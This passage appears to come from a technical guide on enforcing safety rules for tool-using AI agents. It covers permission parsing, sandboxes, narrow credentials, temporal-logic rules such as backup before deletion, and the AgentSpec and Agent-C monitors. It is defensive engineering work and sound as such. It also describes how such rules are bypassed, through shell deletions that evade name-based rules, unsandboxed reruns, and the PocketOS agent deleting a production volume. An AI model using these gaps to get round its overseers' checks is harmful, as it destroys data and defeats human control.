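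Claude Code goes further with prohibitions, applying a deny rule if any part of the command matches, even inside a loop. It also recognizes a fixed list of programs that run other programs, such as `timeout`, and checks the command they run. When its parser can't make sense of the whole line, Claude Code doesn't assume that the line only reads data, and a person has to approve it. The same applies to any command of more than 10,000 characters.

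The developers still advise against relying on parsing. Anthropic writes that a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". The rule matches text, and the same program can be started in more than one way. Microsoft describes automatic approval of terminal commands as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Its parsers may miss parts of a command, and they use the grammar for bash to read commands for two other shells, zsh and fish. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* adds that a command matching a rule "isn't proof that its effects are safe".

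Parsing helps when one shell tool has many effects, but it can't show what a script will do. It comes with the harness, so it adds little work for the operator beyond extra approval prompts for commands the parser can't read. The larger risk is that the operator misunderstands what a rule does. In VS Code, setting a command to `false` requires approval for it but doesn't block it. In some sessions, the editor can approve a command before checking the rule if it classifies the command as read-only or runs it in a sandbox.

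### Checking the arguments

Argument checks work badly on shell text. Anthropic calls patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile" and gives the example of a rule meant to limit `curl` to GitHub addresses, which doesn't account for some common ways of writing the command. A tool such as `delete_records` is easier to check because the harness receives each argument as a separate field.

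However, each of Claude Code's built-in argument rules can only test one top-level field against a fixed value or a text pattern, so it can't express "more than 500 customers". Claude Code also ignores argument rules in settings files for tools from an MCP server, so the operator has to pass those rules on the command line. The database tools would probably come from such a server, so a hook is the better place for the check. The hook can count the customers who match the condition in the call and refuse a deletion above the limit. The count may change before the deletion runs, so the tool should apply the limit again as it deletes.

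*ToolFence* (2026) ties each sensitive argument to an exact value. In its example, a tool called `send_money` takes a recipient and an amount. A separate model call produces a plan that marks which arguments are sensitive. That call reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside content that an attacker could have written. When the agent later proposes a payment, ToolFence requires the recipient and amount to match the approved values, and the approval covers only one payment. An agent with permission to use `send_money` therefore still can't pay a new recipient without approval.

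*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that authorising an argument's value doesn't establish that the user asked for the action. When an agent has to choose an item from a list, the paper's policy takes the selection criterion from the user's request, applies it to the list, and requires the agent's argument to match the result.

The same method would catch a mistake that permission lists miss. If an employee asks the agent to delete the records of customers who closed their accounts more than five years ago, the harness can find those customers itself and compare them with the ones in the `delete_records` call. A call that includes a current customer would fail the check. But someone has to write the employee's criterion as a query, and the check will repeat any mistake in that query.

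Argument checks address dangers in a tool call's arguments, but their main drawback is the labour they require. *NOMOS* (2026) objects to hand-written checks, including the four by Reddy and colleagues, because a person has to write and maintain each one. It also warns that an enforcement layer without judgment will carry out a policy's defects exactly as written.

### Replacing a general tool with narrow ones

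An operator can avoid much of this checking by giving the agent tools that do less. For example, the operator could replace `run_query` with two tools, `count_customers`, which takes a closing date and returns a number, and `find_customer`, which takes a customer's ID and returns one record. The operator could also replace the free-form condition in `delete_records` with a closing date and a maximum number of customers. The model then can't accidentally write a condition that matches every customer, although a wrong date could still select the wrong ones.

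A narrow tool's name is a much better guide to its effect than a broad tool's, provided the code does only what the name suggests. Ravindran and Deochake therefore vet tools before admitting them and base their rules on each tool's capabilities and effects. Their system applies the rules with a logic program, which can also account for the task and how tools combine.

A narrow tool protects little if a general one is still available. Anthropic suggests replacing `curl` with Claude Code's `WebFetch` tool, which the operator can limit to chosen web domains. But it notes that an agent with a shell can still reach any address through other programs.

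Narrow tools take time to build, and an agent limited to them can't improvise when it meets an unexpected problem. They are still a good choice for the database agent, which does the same few jobs repeatedly. A general coding agent would need so many narrow tools that its developers usually keep the shell.

### Writing the rule about the protected resource

The operator's real concern is the customer data, whichever tool the agent uses. The ban on "delete" can therefore become a rule about that data:

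> No call to any tool may remove or overwrite the production customer database, any of its tables, or a stored backup. The agent may remove customer records only through `delete_records`, and never all of them.

This version allows the query that counted current customers, and it covers destructive calls that never use the word "delete". The limit of 500 customers and the backup condition still apply to `delete_records`. The operator has to apply the rule separately to each route to the data:

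| Route | How the operator applies the rule |
|---|---|
| `delete_records` | The tool works only on customer records, counts the matches and refuses a request that covers every customer |
| `run_query` | The tool's database login can only read |
| `create_backup` | The tool's storage credential can add a copy but not overwrite or remove one |
| `shell` | The operator removes it, or confines it to a sandbox that cannot reach the database or its credentials |

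Claude Code's file rules show how one rule can cover several tools. An `Edit` rule for a path applies to all the built-in tools that edit files, to the file commands Claude Code recognises in the shell, and to files that a command's output would overwrite. If the path is a link, a deny rule applies when either the link or the file it points to matches, while an allow rule requires both to match. UT Austin's slides likewise advise anyone writing a tool to find the real location before checking it. For a database, the check should identify the actual server, since one database can have several addresses and a test copy can have the same name as the original.

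A resource rule can cover several tools that have the same effect, but only if the software can determine which resources a call will use. That is simple for a tool with a `database` argument and often impossible for a script. The operator also needs an up-to-date list of everything worth protecting, including the backups.

### Sandboxing the programs that a call starts

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. The operating system enforces those limits on the program and everything it starts, so they don't depend on how the model wrote the command. Anthropic says the boundary of Claude Code's sandbox holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

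By default, a command in this sandbox can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It can read most of the computer, including files that contain passwords, unless the operator lists them as off limits. The list of permitted network addresses starts empty, and a command that tries to reach a new address has to wait for a decision.

The sandbox covers only shell commands, so the database agent's MCP tools, such as `delete_records`, run outside it. Its network filter decides by hostname and doesn't inspect encrypted requests. If the operator permits a cloud provider's hostname, the filter treats a request to delete a volume the same as a request to list volumes. A sandbox like this would have stopped the PocketOS deletion only if it had blocked Railway's hostname or kept the agent from reading the token.

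Anthropic also offers credential masking. The command receives a placeholder, and software outside the sandbox replaces it with the real credential when a request goes to an approved host. This protects the credential from theft but doesn't limit what the request can do, so a deletion sent to an approved host would still work.

Sandboxing also makes some work harder. Docker, which runs software in containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and Terraform may fail there on a Mac. Most database drivers can't connect even to a permitted host, because they don't send their traffic through the sandbox's proxy. This is inconvenient for developers but suits this agent, which should reach the database only through its dedicated tools. If the operator excludes a command from the sandbox to make it work, that command runs with the user's full access.

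Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Even when it is on, Claude Code runs commands without it if a required component is missing, and the model can ask to rerun a failed command outside it. The operator can prevent both by setting `failIfUnavailable` to true and `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false. Defaults also differ between products, and VS Code's sandbox doesn't block outgoing network traffic unless the operator configures that separately. For an agent that runs fully unattended, Anthropic considers the shell sandbox insufficient on its own and suggests running the agent inside a container or virtual machine.

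### Limiting credentials and protecting the target

A credential with few permissions protects the data no matter which tool, command or script uses it, because the target system refuses requests outside those permissions. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* warns that, without isolation, exposed credentials can give an agent access to other systems and services. PocketOS's token is an example of such a credential.

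In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator can let one login read a table and another delete rows from it. Only the table's owner, the owner of its schema or an administrator can drop the table. The agent's logins should therefore own nothing, and only the login for `delete_records` should be able to remove customer rows.

Narrow credentials stop most of what a rule on a tool's name misses when a tool is general, when several tools have the same effect, or when a call starts another program. They help less with dangerous arguments, because a login that can delete one customer can usually delete them all. They also take work to set up, because someone has to find out what each tool needs, manage several logins, and make sure the agent can't find a more powerful credential elsewhere on the machine.

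Deletion protection, which Grigorev turned on after his accident, is the strongest safeguard against losing a whole database, because it blocks the deletion even when the agent's credentials would otherwise permit it. Those credentials must not let the agent change the setting, and an engineer who wants to delete the database has to turn it off first. The protection typically covers only the database as a whole, so it won't stop a call that deletes every row.

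That leaves deleting customer rows, which the agent needs to do for its job and the target system will accept. Argument checks and an ordering rule have to make those deletions safe.

### How an ordering rule inherits these gaps

An ordering rule depends on identifying two actions correctly. If the rule is that `delete_records` may run only after `create_backup` has succeeded, a mistake about either action can lose data.

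If the agent removes the customers through `shell`, the trace contains a `shell` call and no `delete_records` call. The rule never triggers, so the harness allows the deletion without checking for a backup. Someone who later searches the trace for broken rules will find none.

The rule also fails if it accepts the wrong call as a backup. If the model calls `create_backup` on the test database, a rule that checks only the tool's name and whether the call succeeded would then allow a deletion from the production database. Accepting shell commands as backups is even riskier. A script called `backup.sh` can finish without an error after copying an empty folder, or it can save the copy somewhere the deletion will also wipe out.

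A third mistake usually does less harm. If the rule fails to recognise a real backup, such as one made by a nightly job, the harness refuses a legitimate deletion. The agent then makes another backup, which takes some time and storage.

The operator should therefore require a backup before any call that could remove customer records from the production database, whatever the tool's name. Only a successful `create_backup` call should count as a backup, and only if its result identifies the same database and a copy in the separate backup store. When the software can't tell what a shell command will do, it should treat the command as a possible deletion and never as a backup.

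## Writing ordering rules such as backup before deletion

Once the software can recognise a deletion and a backup, someone still has to specify the order in which they must happen. Temporal logic is a notation for the order of events, and each formula has one exact meaning, unlike plain English. Computer scientists first used it for programs that may run forever. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) examines a variant for sequences that end, which suits an agent's session. For the database agent, each step in the sequence is one executed tool call and its result.

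### The first version

The simplest useful rule is "no deletion of x until a backup of x has succeeded":

```
¬delete(x) W backup_ok(x)
```

Here x stands for a database, such as `customers`. The term `delete(x)` is true at any step where the agent removes records from x, and `backup_ok(x)` is true at any step where a backup of x succeeds. The symbol ¬ means "not", and W ("weak until") means that the condition on its left must stay true until a step where the condition on its right is true. The formula forbids any deletion from x before the first successful backup of x.

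"Weak" means that the backup never has to happen. An agent that spends the session counting customers makes no backup and deletes nothing, so it follows the rule. The ordinary "until", written U, also requires the right-hand side to become true before the trace ends, so that harmless session would break the rule.

Workflow software has used rules like this for years. *DECLARE* (Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst, 2007) presented a prototype that describes a process by its constraints instead of a fixed sequence of tasks, so people may do anything the constraints don't forbid. Declare's "precedence" constraint is the backup rule without the variable x. Finite-trace logic is now the more common choice for business processes, according to *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026). *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) applies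 the same formula to an agent that books business trips. The agent may not book a train or a flight until it has checked the distance.

### Which backups count

An even shorter rule, `¬delete W backup`, would accept a backup of the wrong database or one that had failed.

With x in the formula, the software tracks each database separately. Anand and colleagues track routes this way, so a distance check for Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. In their system, whoever writes the rule also has to write the test that compares a call's arguments with x.

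A call's result is available only after the call has run. The harness can therefore check that an earlier backup returned "ok", but it has to evaluate a proposed deletion from the deletion's arguments and the history.

A success message is still weak evidence that the data is safe, because a completed backup can disappear along with the original, as happened to both PocketOS and Grigorev. The next version of the rule replaces `backup_ok(x)` with `verified_backup(x)`, which is true only if the result of `create_backup` shows that the copy is of x, that it is stored where the agent's credentials can't delete anything, and that it works. To test the copy, the tool can load it into a scratch database and count the customers. The backup tool, not the model, has to supply these facts.

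The agent should copy the database and test the copy in a single call. If these are separate calls, the agent could copy the database, import 3,000 customers and then test the copy. The test would pass even though the copy lacks the new customers, and a rule that checks only for changes made after the test would miss the import.

### Making a backup lapse

The W form puts no limit on deletions after the first verified backup, and no better definition of a backup can fix this. A backup at 9 a.m. permits a deletion at 5 p.m., regardless of what the agent has added to the database in between. Ready-made tests can have the same fault. In *AgentLTL*, for example, `Before(create_backup, delete_records)` compares only the first backup with the first deletion.

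The repair begins by turning the rule around, so that it looks back from each deletion:

```
G(delete(x) → O verified_backup(x))
```

G stands for "globally" and means "at every step". The arrow means "if … then", and O stands for "once" and means "at this step or an earlier one". Whenever the agent deletes from x, a verified backup of x must already have happened. With the same definition of a backup, the W form permits exactly the same traces.

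Unlike the W form, it is easy to tighten. "Once" is a special case of another operator, S, which means "since". The formula `a S b` is true if b was true at some step, now or earlier, and a has been true at every step after that one. `O verified_backup(x)` is the same as `true S verified_backup(x)`, where "true" imposes no condition on the steps after the backup. The condition needed here is that nothing has changed x:

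```
G(delete(x) → (¬changed(x) S verified_backup(x)))
```

This version refuses every deletion. A deletion itself changes x, so at the step where it happens, `¬changed(x)` is false. The rule has to examine the state just before the deletion, and the operator Y, for "at the previous step", does that:

```
G(delete(x) → Y(¬changed(x) S verified_backup(x)))
```

In words, the agent may delete from x only if a verified backup of x happened earlier and nothing has changed x since that backup. The first step of a trace has no previous step, so Y is false there and the harness blocks a deletion that opens the session. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) defines both operators this way.

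Rules that look back also take exponentially less computation to turn into a state machine than forward-looking rules, and they can express everything that forward-looking rules can (De Giacomo et al., 2020, *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*). People only get this benefit if they write the rule in the backward form from the start, because converting between the two forms also takes a lot of computation.

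The operator still has to define `changed(x)`. If deletions count as changes, every deletion needs a new backup. If the operator exempts deletions made through `delete_records`, one backup can cover ten deletions in a row. This is safe as long as nothing adds or alters records in between, because the backup still contains everything the later deletions can remove. The exemption is probably worth having for a large database with many small deletion jobs.

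Changes made by others are harder to handle, partly because they don't appear in a trace of the agent's calls. Customers also sign up and edit their addresses all day, so a backup of the whole database might lapse within seconds if the harness counted every such change. It is more workable to let x stand for the records the agent is about to delete, such as accounts closed more than five years ago. Those rarely change, and the deletion tool can check whether any have changed since the copy was made.

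### One trace under both versions

Suppose the operator has given the agent a fifth tool, `import_records`, which loads customers from an old system. Deletions count as changes. The table shows nine calls under the first version of the rule, `¬delete(x) W backup_ok(x)`, and under the final one. Each column shows the results when only that rule is in force, and the model sends the same calls in both cases. Every `delete_records` call is a request to remove accounts closed more than five years ago.

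| | Call | What the tool reports if it runs | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `create_backup(test_customers)` | Success, and the copy passes its test | Allow | Allow |
| 2 | `delete_records(customers)` | Accounts removed | Refuse: no backup of `customers` | Refuse: no backup of `customers` |
| 3 | `create_backup(customers)` | Success, but the copy turns out to be empty | Allow, and count it | Allow, but don't count it |
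| 4 | `delete_records(customers)` | Accounts removed | Allow | Refuse: no verified backup |
| 5 | `create_backup(customers)` | Success, and the copy passes its test | Allow | Allow, and count it |
| 6 | `import_records(customers)` | 3,000 old accounts added | Allow | Allow, and the backup lapses |
| 7 | `delete_records(customers)` | Accounts removed | Allow | Refuse: `customers` has changed |
| 8 | `create_backup(customers)` | Success, and the copy passes its test | Allow | Allow, and count it |
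| 9 | `delete_records(customers)` | Accounts removed | Allow | Allow |

The first version allows data loss twice. At call 4, the agent deletes accounts when the only backup copy is empty. At call 7, it deletes any imported accounts that closed more than five years ago, and the backup from call 5 doesn't contain them. The final version blocks both deletions and requires one extra backup, at call 8.

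Neither version blocks a backup or an import. An ordering rule blocks only the action it guards against, such as deletion. The other calls affect whether that action is allowed.

### The rule as a state machine

The harness doesn't have to search the whole trace before each deletion. For each database, it only has to remember whether a current copy exists:

```
 start
   |
   v
+------------------+   verified_backup(x)   +------------------+
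|  NO CURRENT COPY | ---------------------> |   CURRENT COPY   |
|                  |                        |                  |
|  delete: refuse  | <--------------------- |  delete: allow   |
+------------------+       changed(x)       +------------------+
```

After every call that runs, the harness updates that one fact:

```
current = verified_backup(x) or (current and not changed(x))
```

Any other call, such as a query, leaves the state unchanged. A deletion that runs returns the machine to the left-hand state, unless the operator has exempted deletions from `changed(x)`. The first version of the rule has a similar machine but no arrow back to the left, so a single backup unlocks deletions for the rest of the session.

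*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) calls such machines security automata. Its first example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The machine starts in a state that allows both actions, and reading a file moves it to a second state that has no transition for sending. Before each step the program takes, the monitor checks whether the machine's current state has a transition for that step, and terminates the program if it doesn't. A harness usually refuses the call instead and lets the agent continue.

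A refused call must not change the state machine's state. If the harness recorded a refused deletion as a change, it would treat the current backup as out of date even though the data hadn't changed. A failed call may still have changed the data. An import that ends in an error may have loaded half the file, so the harness should count it as a change. It should count a backup only when the result confirms that the backup succeeded.

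Schneider warns that his example works only if "send" covers every way the program can send a message, including ones deep in the system. Similarly, `delete(x)` and `changed(x)` must cover every way x can be deleted or changed.

### Other common rules

The same few operators are enough for most of the ordering rules an operator is likely to need. In the table, ∧ means "and".

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
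| One approval permits one deletion | `G(delete(b) → Y(¬delete(b) S approve(b)))` |
| The backup must be less than 24 hours old | `G(delete(x) → O[0,24h] verified_backup(x))` |
| At most 2,000 customers deleted per session | `G(delete(x) → deleted_so_far + matches ≤ 2000)` |
| No email after reading personal details | `G(send_email → ¬O read_details)` |
| Production or the test copy, but not both | `G(production → ¬O test) ∧ G(test → ¬O production)` |

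In the approval rule, b stands for one batch of customers, because an approval for the whole database would let the agent delete any batch. The formula requires that the agent has not deleted the batch since a person approved the deletion, so each approval works only once. With "once" in place of "since", the agent could keep reusing an old approval. The operator also has to decide what happens to the approval when a deletion times out, because the deletion may have taken effect. The cautious choice is to treat the approval as used.

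The forward form of the approval rule needs the operator "next", because after each deletion it forbids another from the next step on until there is a new approval. De Giacomo and Vardi define "next" as false at the last step of a finite trace, where no next step exists, so a session that ended with a properly approved deletion would break the rule. The backward form avoids this problem.

The time limit uses an interval, which Hublet and colleagues attach to operators such as "once" and "since". Putting the interval inside the final backup rule, as `Y(¬changed(x) S[0,24h] verified_backup(x))`, would measure the 24 hours from the backup to the *previous* call. If the agent made a query 23 hours after the backup and then sat idle for ten hours, the rule would accept a copy that was 33 hours old. It is safer to keep the two rules separate and require both. Schneider showed that a set of monitors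 enforces all of their rules together, because a call runs only if every monitor allows it. He also recommends several small rules over one large one, since people find them easier to understand.

The running total stops an agent from getting around the earlier limit of 500 customers per deletion by making ten deletions of 500 each. In the formula, `matches` is the number of customers the proposed call would remove, and `deleted_so_far` is a total the harness updates from the result of each deletion. Plain temporal logic can't compute this sum, so the rule language also needs arithmetic. De Giacomo and Vardi show that the finite-trace version can't even express that a trace has an even number of steps. Schneider points out that some running sums need ever more memory as the program runs, but he expected real policies to need only modest amounts, which is certainly true of a total with a fixed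 ceiling.

The email rule is a version of Schneider's example. It applies in one direction only, because an email sent before the agent has read any personal details can't reveal them. The rule about production and the test copy has to apply in both directions, so the agent may use only the first database it touches for the rest of the session. Such a rule might have helped PocketOS, whose agent was working in the test environment when it deleted the production volume. But the harness would have had to recognise the `volumeDelete` request as an action on production, which the agent itself had failed to do.

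### What a harness can enforce by refusing calls

Schneider also worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a bad one. The monitor must be able to check each trace on its own. Every violation must show up after a finite number of steps, and no later step may correct it. Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions safety properties. Basin et al. (2012) note that rules that grant access based on past events are safety properties, and the backup rule is a rule of this kind. If the agent deletes records with no verified backup, the trace has broken the rule whatever the agent does next. *AgentLTL* calls the trace up to and including the deletion a "bad prefix". The harness enforces the rule by refusing any call that would complete a bad prefix.

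A duty to do something later has no bad prefix. Suppose the agent must report every deletion to the company's privacy officer:

```
G(delete(x) → F report_ok(x))
```

F stands for "finally" and means "at this step or a later one". An agent that deletes something without reporting it has not yet broken the rule, even ten calls later, because its next call might be the report. The harness therefore never has a call it can refuse on the ground that the duty has failed. If the session ends without a report, the duty has failed, but no calls remain to refuse. Schneider gives the example of a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else until it has served the customer, but it can't make the seller act, and a seller that stops acting altogether has not violated the monitor's rule.

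Formulas from textbooks on programs that run forever can mean something different on an agent's finite trace. On an infinite trace, `G F backup_ok(x)` requires backups to keep happening. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace it requires only that the last step satisfy the condition, so an agent that made no backups until its final call would still comply.

Adding a deadline helps if the deadline counts steps. "Report within three calls of a deletion" has a bad prefix, so the harness can refuse any third call that isn't a report. A deadline in seconds also has a bad prefix, but Schneider shows that stopping the program can't prevent a violation, because the clock keeps running. This problem affects only duties, so the harness can still enforce the 24-hour limit on backups by refusing a late deletion.

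A monitor also can't enforce some secrecy rules exactly, because whether a program leaks a secret can depend on what it would have done had the secret been different, and a single trace doesn't show that. The monitor can enforce only a stricter rule, such as a ban on all email after the agent has read personal details, which also blocks emails that would have revealed nothing. Schneider observes that making a rule of this kind stricter never lets a violation through but may forbid legitimate work. In the extreme case, a harness that refuses every call satisfies the backup rule but prevents all work.

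### Making duties enforceable

Sometimes the rule's author can turn a duty into a precondition. If the privacy officer accepts advance notice, the rule becomes "no deletion until the agent has reported it", which is an ordinary ordering rule. Hublet and colleagues call a rule a "provision" if it depends only on the past and present, and an "obligation" if it depends on the future. If a harness can only refuse calls, its rules should be provisions wherever possible.

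If the report has to come afterwards, perhaps because it must state how many customers the agent removed, the harness can refuse to let the agent finish. It can treat the model's closing reply, the one without a tool call, as an action called `done` and apply a rule to it:

```
G(done → ¬(¬report_ok(x) S delete(x)))
```

The inner part, `¬report_ok(x) S delete(x)`, is true when the agent has deleted from x and no report has succeeded since. The rule forbids `done` while this is true. A trace in which the agent finishes with a deletion unreported is a bad prefix, so the harness can enforce the rule like any other ordering rule. One report at the end covers every deletion before it. If each deletion needs its own report, the rule should identify deletions by batch, as the approval rule does.

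This works only while the agent keeps trying. The harness can hold the session open, but it can't make the model send the report, and the reporting tool may not be working. Anand and colleagues, who block `done` this way, therefore lift the block after a set number of calls. On one of their benchmarks, they lifted it after 25 of the agent's 40 allowed calls. A session can also end without `done`, for example if the harness crashes or the user closes the program. If a missed report would be serious, the company also needs a scheduled job outside the session that looks for unreported deletions.

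Software that can act for itself has more options. *More Enforceable Security Policies* examines monitors that can insert actions of their own or suppress a program's actions without terminating it. Hublet and colleagues go further and enforce deadlines in real time. One of their rules requires a company to delete a person's data within 30 days of a request, as European privacy law demands:

```
G(deletion_request(c,d,u) → F[0,30] delete(c,d,u))
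```

Here u is the person, d is the data, c is the data's category, and time is measured in days. Their software can't prevent a request from arriving, but if the company's system has not acted, it orders the deletion itself just before the deadline. In their case study, it enforced every rule they tested in real time with modest overhead. The method assumes that the software can respond quickly enough and that the company's system always carries out the software's orders.

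For the database agent, this addresses a loss that refusals can't prevent, which is the company keeping records it should have deleted. When the model requests a deletion and no current copy exists, a harness could also run `create_backup` itself and let the deletion proceed if the copy passes its test. That avoids a refusal and a second attempt, but every mistaken deletion request would trigger a full backup. Automatic deletions, which the software runs to meet the 30-day deadline, need the same check because they can also destroy the only copy.

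## How enforcement engines test a call against the history

Suppose the database agent has counted the accounts closed more than five years ago and now proposes `delete_records` on `customers` without having made a backup. Before the harness runs the call, software has to compare it with the backup rule and the trace. AgentSpec and Agent-C, two research systems from 2025, could each catch this call. They differ in where the rule's author writes the part about history and in what the model can do after a refusal.

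### AgentSpec: a trigger, a condition and a response

In the rule language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) present in *AGENTSPEC*, the backup rule could look like this:

```
rule @backup_before_deletion
trigger
    delete_records
check
    !has_current_copy
enforce
    llm_self_examine
end
```

The trigger can be a particular action, as here, or a general event, such as the moment before any action runs, a change in the agent's surroundings, or the end of the task. Each condition under `check` is a function that returns true or false, and the rule fires only if every condition is true. The exclamation mark means "not".

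AgentSpec has no operator for "before" or "since", so the history has to go into the function. The function receives the user's request and the steps taken so far. For a single database, it could be:

```python
def has_current_copy(request, trace):
    current = False
    for call in trace:
        if changed(call):
            current = False
        if verified_backup(call):
            current = True
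    return current
```

The function reruns the backup rule's two-state machine from the start of the trace at each deletion. In the example, the trace contains one query and no backup, so the function returns false. The rule negates that result and therefore fires.

AgentSpec has four general responses. `stop` ends the whole task, which is too blunt here because the agent could have gone on to make a backup. `user_inspection` prompts the user for approval. `invoke_action` runs an action the rule's author chose in advance, such as `create_backup`. `llm_self_examine` tells the model that it broke a rule and prompts it for a corrected action, so of the four it is the closest to an ordinary refusal with a reason.

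The rule is easy to read, but a reviewer has to read the Python to learn whether `has_current_copy` accepts a failed backup. Like any trigger based on a tool name, this one misses a deletion made through `shell`. The general trigger for any action would catch that deletion if a condition can recognise it.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that run code, control a robot arm and drive a car. For the code agent, they used 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, and wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs (79%). The paper claims more than 90%, which fits these counts only without two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the flaw. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them run as harmless. In the category closest to the database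 example, "delete sensitive files", the agent never ran any code, so the experiment didn't test the deletion rule.

The robot completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category without AgentSpec and none with it. One of the robot's rules does depend on earlier steps. When the robot plans to fill a mug with water, find a laptop and `pour`, the `pour` command doesn't name a target, so the check has to identify the laptop from the earlier steps. The car obeyed traffic law in every run of eight scenarios, but its rules were adapted from the project that supplied them. These results show that the language can express many kinds of rule, but they are weaker evidence about how it handles dangers that nobody described beforehand.

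AgentSpec adds little delay. Reading in a rule took about 1.4 milliseconds and evaluating its conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while an average run took 25.4 seconds for the code agent and 9.8 seconds for the robot. Waiting for a person to respond or for the model to answer a second time takes much longer.

### Agent-C: a solver and the proposed call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, put the history into the rule itself. In their system, Agent-C, the backup rule is:

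```
before(
    delete_records(database=d1), True,
    b:create_backup(database=d2),
    d1 == d2 && output(b) == "verified"
)
```

Before any call to `delete_records`, a call to `create_backup` for the same database must have returned "verified". `True` means the rule applies to every deletion. The rule's author could replace it with a condition, such as a minimum number of customers.

Agent-C translates this into first-order logic, which can make statements about all steps or about some step:

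```
∀t ( tool(t) = delete_records →
       ∃s ( s < t ∧ tool(s) = create_backup
                  ∧ database(s) = database(t)
                  ∧ output(s) = "verified" ) )
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". When the model proposes the deletion, Agent-C adds it to a copy of the trace and writes the trace as facts:

```
tool(0) = run_query
tool(1) = delete_records,  database(1) = customers
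```

Agent-C then gives the rule and the facts to Z3, an SMT solver, which checks whether they can all be true together. Step 1 is a deletion, so the rule requires a verified backup at an earlier step. The only earlier step, step 0, was a query. Later steps can't change that, so Z3 finds a contradiction and Agent-C discards the call. If the model proposes `create_backup` instead, there is no contradiction and the call runs. Once its output includes "verified", the deletion passes too.

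Agent-C asks whether the rule *can* still hold, because no trace could guarantee that it will. The agent might always break it on a later step. A duty such as "report after each deletion" therefore never stops a deletion. Agent-C tests these duties when the model tries to finish, and if a report is missing, the session ends with an error. (Anand and colleagues hold the session open instead.)

The backup rule doesn't need a solver, because one remembered fact per database is enough to decide it. A solver helps when a policy has many rules that compare arguments, add up numbers or combine several conditions, since nobody has to write a separate checking function for each. But it can take a long time on a hard formula. Kamath and colleagues limited Z3 to two minutes, and Agent-C accepts a call only if Z3 confirms that the rule can hold, so it refuses the call if the check gives no answer. To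 avoid false blocks, the four checks of Reddy and colleagues instead let a call through if a check crashes, but wrongly allowing a deletion is worse than wrongly refusing one.

### Rules that read the current state

A trace often lacks a fact that a rule needs. If a customer asks a shop's agent about an order, the earlier calls may not show whose order it is. Agent-C lets a rule call a *state check*, a function that the tool's developer writes to look up one fact without changing anything. In the shop, the agent must find the customer's account by email before it can view an order, and a state check must confirm that the order belongs to that account.

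The database agent needs a state check to make backups lapse. Agent-C's `before` is satisfied by any earlier backup, however old, and its grammar doesn't allow one ordering condition inside another, so an author can't directly write "nothing has changed since". Adding this line to the rule's last condition would do the same job:

```
state(unchanged_since_backup(d1)) == true
```

The deletion tool's developer would have to write `unchanged_since_backup`, which can also detect changes that customers make through the website. However, Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data while the agent runs. That assumption doesn't hold for a live customer database, so the deletion tool should repeat the check as it deletes.

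### Making the model write another call

Most harnesses send a refusal back to the model and wait for its next turn. Agent-C first tries to get a different call within the same turn.

A language model writes in *tokens*, short pieces of text, and gives every possible next token a probability. If the operator runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, Agent-C can read these probabilities and rewind the text to an earlier point. It has the model write the tool's name and then one argument at a time. If the model writes a word where the tool requires a number, Agent-C erases only that argument and samples another. Once the call is complete, Agent-C checks it with the solver. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C rewinds to the tool's name, without making the model reprocess the conversation, and samples again with a penalty that makes the same violation less likely.

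The companies behind closed models such as Claude and GPT-5 don't provide the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so Agent-C can't steer the text as the model writes it. Instead, it has to resend the whole conversation and ask for a complete new call.

Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on shop and airline tasks using Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The agent followed the rules in every run with both methods. With rewinding, it completed more tasks (42.1% against 36.5% for shop tasks, 39.3% against 36.7% for airline tasks) and used up to 40% fewer input tokens and 54% fewer output tokens.

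If no attempt passes within a set number of tries, Agent-C adds an error message to the conversation. For closed models, this message may matter more than the resampling. The researchers ran Claude at temperature 0, where a model nearly always picks its most likely token, so it will probably repeat the forbidden call unless the conversation changes, and the error message changes it. In one of their cases, a customer gave an order number and asked to exchange two tea kettles. Qwen3-8B tried to open the order before identifying the customer, and Agent-C rejected the call. On its next turn, the model looked up the customer by name and postcode, and it then completed the exchange.

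Resampling has the same hazard as an ordinary refusal, because the next most likely call may be a deletion through `shell`.

### The test on τ-bench

τ-bench, the forerunner of the τ²-bench that Reddy and colleagues used, gives an agent a written policy, a set of tools and a customer to help. A second language model plays the customer, in this case Claude Sonnet 4.5. There are 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In the shop, the agent must identify the customer before doing anything else, serve only that customer, and get an explicit "yes" before it changes an order.

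Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial tasks to each setting. In these tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling another passenger's flight. They wrote the policies as Agent-C rules and compared Agent-C with three alternatives: no guardrail, AgentSpec with the same policies written in its own language, and DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against the policy document. They ran each experiment three times.

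*Conformance* is the share of runs in which the agent broke no rule. *Utility* is the share in which it broke no rule and completed the task. The table gives both for the ordinary tasks, with conformance first.

| Model and setting | No guardrail | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% / 25.5% | 77.1% / 9.6% | 84.1% / 37.4% | 100% / 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% / 17.3% | 69.4% / 17.0% | 79.3% / 38.7% | 100% / 35.8% |
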